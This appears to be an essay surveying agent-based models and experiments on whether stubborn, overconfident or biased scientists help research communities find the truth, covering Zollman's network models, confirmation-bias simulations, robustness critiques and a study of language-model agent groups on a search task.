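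Economists have long known that individually rational people can do badly together. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues give an example from science, in which a psychologist usually tests whichever theory has done best so far but sometimes explores by testing one at random. The more evidence she has seen, the less she explores. If she works alone, her chance of exploring in round *n* is 1/*n*. She can expect to explore between seven and eight times in the first 1,000 rounds and nearly ten times in the first 10,000. The total grows without limit, and she is certain to find the best theory in the long run.

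Suppose she has two colleagues who follow the same rule, and all three see one another's results. Each now sees three results for every experiment she runs, so the rule lowers her chance of exploring in round *n* to 1/*n*³. All three explore in the first round. After that, there is a 53% chance that none of them will ever explore again. If the best theory was unlucky in the first round, or nobody tested it, they may work on a worse one forever. Exploring less as evidence accumulates isn't obviously unreasonable, but here each person treats her colleagues' results as a reason to stop looking.

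Conversely, devotees, who each keep returning to a favorite theory, succeed as a community where they might fail alone. This holds even within a larger community of people who reason badly, as long as the devotees are connected to one another through other devotees.

*Communication and Diversity* (2014), a lecture on such models, suggests that other apparent conflicts between individual and group rationality may come from judging the two by different standards. Some models count an individual as rational if she picks the option with the highest expected payoff given her beliefs, but count a group as rational if it reliably ends up with the best option. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues avoid this problem by judging both by their reliability. But unreliability is different from overconfidence, and their model leaves out beliefs.

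### Are these traits really vices?

Philosophers usually list dogmatism and closed-mindedness as intellectual vices, as *Against obstructivism* does, but they disagree about what makes a trait a vice. Quassim Cassam thinks that intellectual vices are traits that obstruct knowledge. If he is right, stubbornness that reliably helps a community learn may not be a vice, and its good effects are not paradoxical. Other philosophers think that vice depends on a person's motives or values. On this view, a scientist who is stubborn because she cares more about her reputation than about the truth has a vice even if her field benefits from it.

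One of Smart's examples shows how the label can mislead. In a simulation by Reitter and Lebiere that he describes, agents searched a map for items that kept moving, and groups did best when their members forgot old information at a moderate rate. But an agent who forgets where a ladder used to be is also less likely to go to the wrong city, so forgetting helps the individual as well as the group. The result also appeared only after Reitter and Lebiere removed 17% of the high-performing agents as statistical outliers. With those agents included, the least forgetful agents found the most items.

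Bland describes some of these traits as "unstable vices", though he isn't much interested in what we call them. He means that they are harmful and open to criticism in many situations but very useful in some ordinary ones. That seems a sensible way to talk about stubbornness. Overconfidence is a harder case, because being more confident than the evidence warrants is a mistake by definition, even if good comes of it. But many of the people described in these arguments don't make that mistake, such as Lakatos's risk-taker, who knows the odds, and the lawyer, who needn't believe her own case.

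A trait can be useful in one setting without being good for people to have in general. Mandeville thought private vices served the public only when laws kept them in check, and science needs similar checks. A researcher who ignores a rival's results may do some good in her own research, but the same habit does harm when she reviews the rival's grant application or decides which students to hire.

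Critics worry that personalized search engines strengthen confirmation bias by showing people what they already agree with. Smart replies that this could keep different groups exploring different ideas. He suggests that designers might deliberately exploit or even amplify people's biases, though he expects the proposal to be controversial. He also admits that groups with different views may hardly talk to one another online, so the open argument that Mercier and Sperber rely on may never take place. He therefore proposes that an outside body, such as an intelligence agency, compare what the separate groups find. The biased searchers are then useful only if that body judges their work fairly.

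### The case for humility

A former editor of the journal *Philosophy of Science*, writing in The Conversation, argues that intellectual humility, meaning the recognition that one's beliefs might be wrong, is a better attitude for scientists. This doesn't require doubt. Humble scientists can hold strong views and pursue them vigorously, but they also take other people's evidence seriously and tolerate research that looks hopeless to them.

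The essay uses the physicist Lord Kelvin as a warning. In 1902 he said he saw no hope for the airplane, a little over a year before the Wright brothers flew. But Kelvin was overconfident that other people's work would fail, while the usual defense of stubbornness concerns confidence in one's own work. His kind of overconfidence tends to narrow a field, since a famous physicist who calls an approach hopeless can discourage others from trying it.

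Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor who campaigned for better hygiene in hospitals, is a better example for the defenders. He persisted against opposition, and he was right. But the doctors who rejected his advice were also very sure of themselves. Their confidence helped make his persistence necessary and contributed to a disastrous delay. Humbler doctors might have tested his idea sooner.

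Humble scientists would provide much of what these philosophers wanted from stubborn ones, because they can defend a struggling theory while admitting its poor record and letting other people attack it. But humility doesn't motivate anyone to work on an idea that is unlikely to succeed. That motivation would have to come from a salary, a secure job or an unusual interest in the problem.

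## What do simulations of stubborn and biased scientists show?

The philosophers who defended stubborn scientists disagreed about how much stubbornness a field needs, and they had no way to measure it. In a simulation, the modeler can test this by making every scientist more stubborn, changing nothing else, and counting how often the community finds the truth. Much of this work builds on a network model that Kevin Zollman published in 2010. He wanted to understand how a field could avoid the mistake made in stomach ulcer research, where doctors dropped the correct theory after one persuasive study.

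### Zollman's model

Each scientist in the model faces a bandit problem with two methods. One succeeds in 50% of trials and the other in 49.9%, but the scientists don't know these rates. In each round, every scientist picks a method, tries it 1,000 times and counts the successes. She learns about the other method only if one of her contacts has tried it. Zollman assumed that a method's chance of success never changes, although he accepted that a real theory may run out of easy applications or open up new ones.

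A beta distribution represents a scientist's beliefs about a method. It is a curve that shows how plausible she finds each possible success rate from 0 to 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape and work like tallies of the successes and failures she has seen. Her best estimate of the success rate is the distribution's mean, α/(α+β). When she sees *s* successes in *n* trials, she adds *s* to α and *n* − *s* to β, as Bayes's law requires.

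Each simulated scientist starts with a random α and β between 0 and 4 for each method, so the scientists have different opinions but hold them very weakly. Each scientist then always uses the method she rates higher and never tries the other just to learn about it. Zollman thought this was fairly realistic, because scientists get rewarded for current successes and would rather leave the exploring to their colleagues.

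Zollman arranged the scientists in three kinds of network. In a cycle, each scientist sees her own results and those of two neighbors. In a complete network, each sees everyone's results. A wheel is a cycle with one extra scientist in the middle, who exchanges results with all the others. After 10,000 rounds, he counted a community as a failure if even one scientist had not settled on the better method.

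### How shared results can mislead everyone

The two methods are so similar that the evidence is often misleading. If a scientist tries each method 1,000 times, the worse one does at least as well as the better one about 49% of the time. A community would need about two million trials of each method to expect a gap of two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

A run of bad luck with the better method can lead scientists to abandon it permanently. Scientists who overrate the method they are using will find out, because they keep testing it, but once they have all given up on a method, nothing corrects their estimate of it. If everyone's estimate of the better method falls below 49.9% and they all switch to the worse one, they will probably never switch back.

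Zollman found that this happened most often in the complete network and least often in the cycle, with the wheel in between. In a complete network of seven, each scientist sees 7,000 trials in the first round, while her initial opinion of a method counts for at most eight trials. All seven soon have nearly the same estimates, so they tend to choose the same method. In a cycle, everyone sees a different set of results. A few neighbors may give up on the better method after some unlucky results while scientists elsewhere keep testing it.

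He also simulated every possible network of up to six scientists, and the networks with more connections did worse on average. He cautioned that the size of the difference depends on the success rates one chooses.

### Strong priors

If communities fail because members give up too quickly, stubborn members might help. In Zollman's model, a scientist is stubborn if she has a strong prior, meaning her initial α and β are large. Suppose three scientists all start with an estimate of 0.5 and then see 8 successes in 12 trials. The first starts with α and β both equal to 4, so her new estimate is (4 + 8)/(8 + 12), or 0.60. The other two start with larger values, so their estimates move less.

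| Initial α and β | Trials the prior is worth | Estimate before | Estimate after 8 successes in 12 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Zollman made the priors stronger by drawing α and β from wider ranges. This makes the scientists' disagreement last longer. It doesn't make them disagree more at the start, because an estimate depends only on the ratio of α to β.

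With a maximum of 1,000 for α and β, the results were much like those for weak priors. At a maximum of about 3,000, the three networks did almost equally well, though slightly worse than a cycle with weak priors. With even stronger priors, the order reversed, and the complete network did best by far. The cycle did badly, mostly because its members hadn't agreed on a method after 10,000 rounds.

Stubborn scientists need to share their results. Suppose a scientist's prior counts as much as 6,000 trials of each method, and she starts out thinking that the worse method succeeds 70% of the time and the better one 30%. She will need about 2,400 rounds to change her mind if she sees 1,000 typical trials of each method per round, and about 800 if she sees 3,000. In a cycle, she may see no trials of the better method, because her two neighbors may agree with her.

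Limited communication and strong priors can each protect a community from settling on an approach too early, but together they can leave it divided. Kitcher's and Strevens's models don't have this problem because everyone in them can tell when an approach has succeeded, whereas in Zollman's model the holdouts have to be persuaded.

Scientists with strong priors are overconfident in the sense of overprecision, because they act as if they had seen thousands of trials before they have seen any data. But all the scientists' priors are drawn from the same range, and about half the community starts out on each method. This is very different from a field in which one champion defends an unpopular idea, or in which all the stubborn people defend the popular one.

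### Ignoring surprising results

Zollman's stubborn scientists still use all the evidence they see, whereas people with confirmation bias often ignore evidence they don't like. In 2024, Gabriel and O'Connor first published a version of the model where scientists have weak priors but sometimes reject their colleagues' results. They describe it in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning* (2026).

When a colleague reports a result, the scientist calculates λ, the probability of exactly that number of successes given her beliefs. She accepts the result with probability λ^*t*, where *t* measures her intolerance. If *t* is 0, she accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, she accepts the result 56% of the time when *t* is 0.25, 32% when *t* is 0.5, and 18% when *t* is 0.75. She always accepts her own results.

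Gabriel and O'Connor's 2026 simulations used groups of three to eleven scientists who shared all their results. As *t* rose from 0 to 0.75, the groups agreed on the better method more often. A scientist biased toward the better method needs more bad results before she abandons it, so somebody usually keeps testing it until the evidence is clear. The 2024 simulations gave similar results on several kinds of network. On easy problems, raising *t* helped little or not at all, because unbiased groups nearly always succeeded anyway.

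How much credit confirmation bias deserves is debatable. A scientist who is almost certain that a method succeeds half the time would be least surprised by exactly 500 successes in 1,000 trials, but even that result has a probability of only 2.5%. If *t* is 0.5, she accepts it 16% of the time, and she accepts a report of 450 successes only about 1% of the time. She therefore favors results that fit her beliefs, but she ignores most of those too. Ignoring so many results has much the same effect as putting her in a sparser network.

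Another result supports this. Gabriel and O'Connor found that bias helped less when scientists ran only 10 trials per round, even though the problem was harder. With fewer trials, each possible result is less improbable, so the scientists reject fewer results.

However, in 2024 they also tried a version where a scientist considers only which method a result favors. The more confident she is that this method is better, the more likely she is to accept the result. A confident scientist then accepts nearly everything that agrees with her, which is closer to what people usually mean by confirmation bias. Groups still did better with the bias than without it, so the benefit doesn't depend on scientists ignoring nearly everyone.

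In both versions, scientists have at least a small chance of accepting any result, so the group always agrees eventually. Gabriel and O'Connor also tried a harsher rule in 2024, under which a scientist discards every result whose probability is below a fixed threshold. Some groups then split permanently, because scientists who favored the worse method discarded the other side's results as too improbable. As the threshold rose, fewer groups reached the correct consensus. A low threshold had little effect on how many individual scientists ended up with the right belief, and sometimes slightly increased the number, but a high threshold clearly reduced it.

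Gabriel and O'Connor note the same pattern in models where scientists communicate less or distrust members of another group. A little of either can help, but too much leaves the community polarized. They also predict, but haven't tested, that confirmation bias will help more when there are more than two methods, because there is then more than one inferior method for a group to get stuck on.

### The trade-off between speed and accuracy

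Communities of biased scientists become more accurate by taking longer to agree. In Gabriel and O'Connor's 2026 simulations, every unbiased group reached a consensus within 10,000 rounds. When *t* was 0.25 or 0.5, more than 99% of groups had agreed by the end of the 20,000-round runs. When *t* was 0.75, the runs lasted 30,000 rounds, and a few percent of groups still hadn't agreed.

Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how long people will use the answer. In an invented example, an unbiased community settles immediately and has a 70% chance of choosing the better method. A biased community has an 80% chance, but it settles only after 10,000 rounds split evenly between the two methods. A scientist who uses the worse method loses one success per round on average. During the split, the biased community loses 0.5 successes per scientist in each round, compared with 0.3 in the unbiased one,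 so it ends the split 2,000 successes per scientist behind. After that it loses only 0.2 per round, 0.1 less than the unbiased community, so it needs another 20,000 rounds to catch up.

A long argument over which treatment is better may be worthwhile if doctors will use the better one for a century, but if they need a decent treatment this year, they may do better to settle quickly and accept a higher risk of choosing the wrong one.

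Each scientist also has a reason to use her colleagues' results right away. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who wants the highest expected payoff can't expect to do worse by using free evidence. A scientist who ignores her colleagues' results will tend to make worse choices in the meantime, even if her community eventually learns more because of it.

The delay also makes it hard to tell from a real community's current disagreements whether it will eventually agree. Under moderate bias, a group may stay split for thousands of rounds before it agrees on the better method. During that time, an observer couldn't easily distinguish it from a group that would stay divided forever.

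A similar trade-off appears when scientists design something instead of choosing between two methods. Boroomand and Smaldino (2023), in *Superiority Bias and Communication Noise Can Enhance Collective Problem Solving*, used an NK landscape, a standard model of problems whose parts interact. A solution has *N* parts, and the value of each part depends on *K* others. When *K* is zero, improving each part separately leads to the best solution. When *K* is larger, changing any single part of a good solution may make it worse, even though a very different solution would be better.

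In Boroomand and Smaldino's simulation, people in a network search for solutions and can copy one another. In the version with superiority bias, they copy a colleague only if her solution is substantially better than their own. This can help the group find better solutions to complex problems, much as seeing fewer guesses helped participants in the number-search experiment by Mason and colleagues. Boroomand and Smaldino describe their results as a trade-off between the quality of a solution and the time and resources a team spends on it.

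An unbiased laboratory might reasonably refuse to copy a slightly better solution if it has already bought its equipment and switching is expensive. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* explains many such results by two effects. A mechanism can widen the range of solutions that a group considers, or it can slow the spread of solutions between members. Superiority bias slows the spread, as would any other reason for being reluctant to copy.

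### When the biased individual benefits too

Confirmation bias can also help by making people act more decisively. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, 2024) simulates agents that learn by trial and error, using a simple model that psychologists apply to people and animals. Each agent estimates what each of two options is worth, and after every result it moves its estimate part of the way toward that result.

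An unbiased agent moves its estimate 10% of the way toward each new result. A typical biased agent in the simulations moves 15% of the way when the result supports its latest choice and 5% when the result counts against it. A supporting result can be a win from the chosen option or another agent's loss from the other option. Suppose an agent working alone values its chosen option at 0.2, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. After a win, the unbiased agent raises its estimate to 0.28 and the biased agent to 0.32. After a loss, the unbiased agent lowers its estimate to 0.08 and the biased agent to 0.14.

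Zollman's scientists always use the method they rate higher, but Bergerot and colleagues' agents sometimes choose the option they rate lower, especially when their two estimates are close. In all three environments tested, the true difference in value was 0.4, and an agent that estimated it perfectly would still choose the worse option about 17% of the time. Bias tends to exaggerate the estimated difference, so an agent that has correctly identified the better option chooses it more consistently. *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, on which Bergerot and colleagues build, gives this explanation for agents that learn alone.

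Bergerot and colleagues let every agent see all the others' choices and results. When the two options won 90% and 70% of the time, unbiased agents in groups of five ended up choosing the better option with a probability of 84%. A bias of three to one, as in the example, raised this to 95%, but a bias of nine to one raised it only to 87%. In pairs, the nine-to-one bias lowered the probability from 85% to 69%.

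Large groups could tolerate more bias because someone was usually trying the neglected option and reporting its failures. In a pair, each agent could become attached to a different option, with too little information from others to correct the one that was wrong. The best level of bias was usually between two and three to one, but when both options rarely succeeded, stronger bias kept helping until the gains leveled off.

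This is good evidence that a biased way of learning can be useful, but it provides little support for the idea that individuals' mistakes benefit only the group. The agents usually earn more because of their bias. The bias helps them partly because they don't reliably act on their own estimates. A scientist who always worked on the program she rated highest would gain nothing from exaggerating its lead.

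The environments in these simulations never changed. Bergerot and colleagues suspect that confirmation bias would be a disadvantage if they did, because biased agents are slow to leave a favorite option.

### Biased arguments

Scientists also exchange arguments, which can have different effects from exchanging data. *The Wisdom of the Small Crowd* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2023) simulates groups of 11 to 501 people discussing a true claim. Each person starts with a random credence in the claim, and the average starts above 50%. One person gives an argument for the side she favors, everyone else updates their credence, and then another person speaks.

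Listeners with myside bias overrate arguments for their own side and underrate arguments against it, and more so the stronger their belief. Suppose a person has a credence of 80% in a claim and hears an argument that should halve her odds that it is true. Without bias, her credence would fall to 67%. With the bias parameter at a middling value of 0.5, it falls only to 75%.

Before any discussion, a majority of the group was right in about 84% of the simulations. After an unbiased discussion, this fell to 65% in groups of 11 and 52% in groups of 501. In small groups where everyone was equally prone to bias, more bias led to more correct majorities, but never more than before the discussion. Baccini and colleagues found that bias helped here only because fewer people changed their minds, which limited the damage from discussion.

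The results depended heavily on who was biased. Discussion led to correct majorities more often than it did among unbiased people when those who started out right were more biased than those who started out wrong, and less often when they were less biased. A field can't use this to decide who should be stubborn unless it already knows who is right.

One reason these results differ from Zollman's is that both sides in these simulations are equally likely to produce a strong argument, so further discussion provides no new evidence about which side is right. In Zollman's model, further experiments gradually favor the better method, so the community has much more to gain from a stubborn minority that gives it time to collect evidence.

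## Do the simulation results survive changes in their assumptions?

Zollman's simulated scientists chose between two methods that succeed in 50% and 49.9% of trials, and each group had at most a handful of scientists. Other modelers have since changed these numbers, and some have rebuilt the model with different assumptions about how scientists work.

### Easy problems and large communities

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings. They mainly used an earlier version from 2007, in which everyone knows that the old method succeeds half the time but nobody knows whether a new one is slightly better or slightly worse. They varied the better method's success rate from 50.1% to 70%, the number of trials per round from 1 to 6,000, and the number of scientists from 4 to 100. For each setting,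 they ran at least 10,000 simulations and compared the cycle, where scientists see only two neighbors' results, with the complete network.

With ten scientists running 1,000 trials each, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared when the method succeeded 52.5% of the time.

The advantage disappears because misleading results become rare. Suppose five of the ten scientists try the new method and together run 5,000 trials. If its true success rate is 50.1%, there is a 44% chance that it succeeds in fewer than half of them and looks worse than the old method. At 51% the chance is 8%, and at 52.5% it is about one in 5,000. A sparse network protects scientists from their colleagues' unlucky results, so it helps little when such results are rare. They become common again when batches of data are small. If each of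 the five scientists runs only 10 trials, a method that succeeds 51% of the time has a 39% chance of looking worse than the old one.

Large communities also need less protection, because they collect more data. With 100 scientists and a success rate of 50.1%, the complete network settled on the better method in 99.12% of simulations, and the cycle did so in all of them. But the cycle took 1,977 rounds on average, about a hundred times as long as the complete network's 20.

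Rosenstock and colleagues found no setting where the complete network was more accurate than the cycle, so Zollman's ordering may hold everywhere, but by amounts too small to detect. The effect also faded in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, where scientists sometimes explore at random, although Rosenstock and colleagues tried far fewer settings there.

These tests changed who hears from whom without changing how stubborn the scientists were. The same explanation should still apply to stubbornness, because a strong prior also works by keeping somebody on the better method through a run of bad luck. On an easy problem, it should therefore only cause delay. This fits Gabriel and O'Connor's results, in which biased groups gained little or nothing on easy problems. The case for stubbornness is therefore strongest in a small field with little data and closely matched approaches.

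Even there, restricting communication is an odd remedy, since it withholds data from people who already have too little. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer stubborn or exploratory scientists, who keep investigating both theories even when one looks less promising and can still use everyone's results. They also suggest requiring more data before a field accepts or rejects a theory. But they define a stubborn scientist by what she works on, and she could keep investigating both theories while holding accurate beliefs about them.

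### Theories that develop and scientists who argue

In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) changed the basic assumptions about science in Zollman's model, which stay the same when only the numbers are varied. They altered how the model represents the success of rival theories, how scientists interact, and how scientists decide which theory to work on. They concluded that the effect of connecting scientists more closely depends heavily on context.

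Their subject was connectedness, so their work bears only indirectly on stubborn scientists, but all three assumptions matter to the argument for stubbornness. In Zollman's model, a method's chance of success never changes. If a young theory improves as people develop it, as Popper thought, an accurate estimate of its current success may be a poor guide to its future, and a scientist who stays with it does more good than she would in the model. If an old theory is running out of easy applications, a scientist with a strong prior will be slow to notice. Zollman's scientists also switch methods as soon as their estimates cross. If real scientists have reasons to wait, such as the cost of new equipment, they already have some of the protection that strong priors are supposed to provide. And if scientists criticize their colleagues' results before relying on them, they will accept fewer misleading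 ones.

*An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry* (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018) presents a model built around criticism. Each theory in the model is a branching tree of hypotheses, and a scientist needs 30 working days to investigate each hypothesis fully. As she works, she may find that a hypothesis from a rival theory attacks hers. She then looks for a defense, which is another part of her own theory that attacks the rival hypothesis. Every so often she counts how many hypotheses each theory can defend against all the attacks she knows of, and she changes theories if her own has fallen too far behind.

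Borg and colleagues simulated groups of 10 to 100 scientists who shared everything with their close collaborators, and varied how often they shared recent findings with outsiders. More sharing generally helped or did no harm, even though reading other people's results took time away from research. When collaborators all worked on the same theory, groups that always shared with outsiders finished faster than groups that sometimes did, with similar success. Groups that never shared with outsiders were the slowest and least successful.

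Borg and colleagues also simulated biased scientists, who hide from outsiders any attacks they find on their own theory. This bias made the community less successful when collaborators all worked on the same theory, but it made little difference when they worked on different theories, perhaps because colleagues on the rival theory already knew about the weaknesses. This is similar to what we would expect from David Hull's view that rivals keep one another honest.

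This is not the opposite of Zollman's result, because concealment is different from stubbornness. Every scientist in the model is a little stubborn, since she responds to an objection by looking for an answer, much as Lakatos described. The biased ones differ in what they tell other people. The two models also have different criteria for success. Zollman required everyone to agree on the better method. Borg and colleagues required only that no theory have more people working on it than the best one, so a field that stays divided can count as a success in their model but not in Zollman's.

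In *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad compared three kinds of communication in one simulation. Ten simulated scientists spent 100 rounds testing a true hypothesis. In parallel runs, they shared their raw results, averaged their beliefs with their neighbors', or announced whether they believed the hypothesis. Depending on the circumstances, sharing results or averaging beliefs beat not communicating. Announcing beliefs generally made groups less accurate than no communication did.

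Everyone in Assaad's simulation receives a new piece of evidence every round, whatever they believe, whereas in Zollman's model evidence about a method stops arriving once everyone has abandoned that method. Whether stubbornness helps in a model may depend more on this difference than on any other.

### Explorers and extractors

Variety can come from stubborn scientists, but also from scientists who like to work far from everyone else. In 2009 Weisberg and Muldoon simulated scientists moving around a landscape where neighboring points are similar research approaches and the important results are on high ground. Mavericks avoided approaches that other people had tried, while followers went to the best approach that somebody nearby had already used. Weisberg and Muldoon claimed that communities with both types were ideal in many fields.

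Thoma, in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, pointed out that all-maverick communities did best in Weisberg and Muldoon's own figures. Within 200 rounds, 400 mavericks found more than 90% of the worthwhile approaches, while 400 followers got stuck at 17%. Thoma attributed this gap to two implausible assumptions. Followers spent much of their time repeating finished work, which counted for nothing in the model, and nobody could see or move more than one step.

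In her version, nobody repeats work on purpose. Explorers go as far as they can from what others have done, and extractors do new work close to the best existing work. When scientists could see and move only one step, explorers still did better without extractors most of the time. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value in the landscape, compared with 8% for an even mixture. When they could see and move three or more steps, mixed communities did best because extractors could find successful explorers and follow them. At ten steps, including some explorers also made progress much more predictable.

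When scientists could see and move anywhere, mixtures still did best, but progress slowed again because extractors neglected the lower of the landscape's two hills as soon as somebody found the higher one. This is a form of Kitcher's crowding problem. So the division of labor helps when scientists are flexible and well informed, but too much of both can slow a field's progress.

At a range of ten steps, extractors found more than four times as much value per person as explorers did. Thoma asks why anyone would then choose to explore, and suggests that grants for novel work, fame, or the thrill of doing something new might compensate. Overconfidence could also lead scientists to explore, since a scientist who overrates her chances in unknown territory would go there without these rewards. But explorers in the model follow a rule for moving and have no beliefs about their prospects, so the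 results don't show whether they should be overconfident or merely adventurous.

### The researcher who never updates

Holman and Bruner (2015) added a more dangerous kind of stubborn agent to this family of models. She never updates her beliefs, and she reports data biased toward the conclusion she wants. A company that will defend its drug whatever the trials find would be an example. Rosenstock and colleagues report that more closely connected communities did better in these simulations.

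To see why, suppose nine honest scientists are testing a new drug that works 51% of the time against an old one that works 50% of the time. A tenth researcher is biased and reports a success rate of 45% for the new drug. In a complete network, everyone sees all ten results, which average 50.4%, and correctly prefers the new drug. In a cycle, each of the biased researcher's neighbors sees two honest sets of results and one biased set, which average 49%. Both neighbors will tend to give up on the better drug, and more data of the same kind would only make them more confident that it is worse.

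Zollman's scientists with strong priors differ from this researcher in two ways. They report what they find, so colleagues can learn from their experiments even while disagreeing about what the results mean. They also eventually change their minds if they see enough evidence. A scientist who refuses to change her mind but reports honestly is a lesser problem. She may prevent a complete consensus, and her experiments may be a waste of money, but she won't mislead anyone systematically.

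Stubbornness is useful only if it affects which experiments a researcher runs and not how she reports the results. Overconfidence makes this separation harder to maintain in practice. A researcher who is certain that her method works may discard a failed trial as a technical error and believe that she is being careful. Her reported success rate is then biased, even though she never intended to deceive anybody.

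### Do people behave like simulated scientists?

People aren't very good at following the rules that modelers give their agents. Some of the best evidence comes from laboratory experiments on information cascades. Each person in turn privately draws a few marbles from a bag, then tells the others whether she thinks it contains more red or more blue ones. After a few identical announcements, a rational person should go along with them even if her own marbles suggest the opposite, so later announcements would add almost no information about the bag.

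Experiments largely confirm that groups waste information in this way, according to Zollman's 2025 survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*. But some people stubbornly ignore the crowd and go by the marbles they drew themselves, which gives everyone after them something to learn from. When people have to pay for a private draw, they buy it too often, which suggests that they overvalue their own information. People are also quite credulous, and they hurt the group by failing to discount later announcements that merely follow earlier ones.

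Experiments on networks have given more mixed results. In 2012 Mason and Watts had groups of sixteen people search a map for high-scoring points over fifteen rounds. Each person could see the choices and scores of three others. Information could reach everyone in fewer steps in some networks than in others. In an earlier simulation by Lazer and Friedman, slower networks had done better on complex problems because their members kept exploring. Mason and Watts found that the faster networks did better, even on complex maps.

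They thought the simulation misrepresented how people copy. People copied their neighbors only partly and inaccurately, so the group kept enough variety even when information spread quickly. Data from 29 of their sessions support this. People chose a point close to one of their neighbors' previous choices only 54% of the time, and at the end of a game two members of a group were still about 10 units apart on average, on a map 100 units wide.

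The evidence for this result is weaker than it may sound. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) reanalyzed these sessions and found that the advantage of faster networks was statistically significant across the 232 individual games (p = 0.010), but not at the usual 0.05 level when the games were averaged for each of the eight networks (p = 0.082). Everyone also had exactly three contacts in every network, so the experiment did not test Zollman's comparison between scientists who see a few colleagues' results and scientists who see everyone's.

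In other experiments, slower or sparser networks did better. In the number-search experiment by Mason and colleagues (2008), they did better on harder problems. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reports that Derex and Boyd (2016) found that partly connected groups beat fully connected ones at innovations that required combining separately developed lines of work. If everyone had seen the first line of work succeed, they might never have developed the second.

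Zollman's survey lists Mason and Watts among the experiments in which limiting information can help, but their main finding suggests the opposite. Differences in how people copy may explain the conflict with the other experiments. Hemmatian and colleagues cite work by Barkoczi and Galesic in which groups did best when the network and the learning strategy had opposing effects. A fast network worked well if people followed the majority, which preserves some variety, but less well if they all copied the best performer. By the same reasoning, a community of people who copy badly may already have as much inertia as it needs, and making its members more stubborn could slow it down without any benefit.

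### Groups of language models

He and colleagues gave the Mason and Watts task to groups of sixteen AI agents, all run on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available language model from OpenAI. They used the same eight networks and 60 new maps at three levels of difficulty, and each type of agent played 480 games.

With the ordinary instructions, agents started at the exact center of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first choices, so sixteen agents learned in the first round what one could have learned alone. He and colleagues then added a sentence telling each agent to pick its first point at random, and average scores over the whole game rose by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. By comparison, the gap between the best and worst networks was less than 3 points.

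Faster networks helped the agents that started at random, as they had helped people, but had no detectable effect on the agents that started in the center. Slower networks were no more useful on harder maps than on easier ones, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's prediction. By the last round, the network had no detectable effect on either kind of agent, because nearly all of them had gathered in the same area.

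The language-model agents copied more than people did. Those that started at random chose points close to a neighbor's previous choice 86% of the time, and copying was only modestly associated with doing well. Groups of simple search programs, which followed explicit rules for balancing exploration against known rewards, beat both kinds of agent. They found a point within one unit of the top score in 91–99% of games, compared with 62–76% for the agents that started at random and 25–54% for those that started in the center.

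These results come from one model and one style of instruction, and He and colleagues warn that the habits they observed may not appear in others. Hemmatian and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of language-model agents in which moderately sparse networks did best. Still, the experiment is an example of a group that suffered badly from too little variety and gained a lot from a random first move, without any agent becoming more confident.

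In *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) tested 18 kinds of network on 30 tasks, using simpler agents that search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. Averaged over all tasks, features of the network changed performance by only 0.07 standard deviations, but for some kinds of task the effect was as large as 1.84. Denser networks helped agents coordinate but hindered them when they had to balance conflicting goals.

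The results also depended on how far an agent could search in one step. Groups of eight with no connections did 6.7% better than fully connected groups when agents could search widely, but fully connected groups did 7.3% better when agents could make only tiny changes. At intermediate search distances, unconnected groups found better solutions but took longer, the same trade-off that appeared with biased scientists.

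### What such idealized models can support

Rosenstock and colleagues think these models can point to effects that might occur in real communities and are worth investigating. They would take an effect more seriously if it survived many changes to the model, or if there were good reason to think a particular field met the model's conditions. The benefit of sparse networks is not very robust to changes in the model, and nobody knows which real communities meet its conditions. The need for transient diversity is more robust, since it holds in all the models they discuss.

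*What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* goes further and argues that the simulations in the recent literature don't justify conclusions about actual science, and that treating them only as accounts of how something could happen doesn't solve the problem. It says they could provide evidence for philosophical and historical claims if they first passed two kinds of robustness analysis. *Some lessons from simulations of scientific disagreements* adds that the models support conflicting advice, and that modelers haven't yet established which type of real inquiry each one represents. Borg and colleagues likewise call their own model too simple to be fully informative about scientific practice.

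This is probably too strict when the models are used only to refute a general claim. Before Zollman, someone could have believed that a community of scientists who update correctly and share everything must do at least as well as one whose members are slow to change their minds. One clear counterexample refutes that, even if it is artificial. But it takes much more to show that a particular field would benefit from stubborn members, and still more to show how many it needs.

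In his survey, Zollman makes the fairly modest claim that models and experiments consistently find that variety in what people try or believe helps a group search for answers to difficult problems but matters little for easy ones. Unreasonably strong initial opinions are one of several ways to maintain this variety, and he warns that these methods often have serious drawbacks. Many of the models' predictions about whole communities remain untested. The network experiments described here varied people's connections or an AI agent's first move, but none compared groups of overconfident people with groups of well-calibrated ones.

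## Is it overconfidence that helps, or only disagreement?

A field can have the variety that helps it solve hard problems without anyone misjudging the evidence, so the case for overconfidence depends on whether misjudgment adds any benefit beyond that variety.

Suppose again that the evidence gives approach A a 70% chance and approach B a 30% chance, and that three out of ten researchers work on B. They could have come to work on B in at least five ways.

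- They agree with everyone about the odds but take different tasks. They work on B because seven people are already working on A.
- Their priors differ. They came from a neighboring field where ideas like B often worked, so the same evidence leaves them thinking that B is slightly more likely than A.
- They have strong priors. They favored B before the evidence turned against it, and it takes a lot of evidence to move them.
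- They inflate their own program's chances. They would give B a 30% chance if it were someone else's idea, but they give it 55% because it is theirs.
- They overweight their private evidence. Each ran a small pilot study that favored B and treats it as much more informative than it was.

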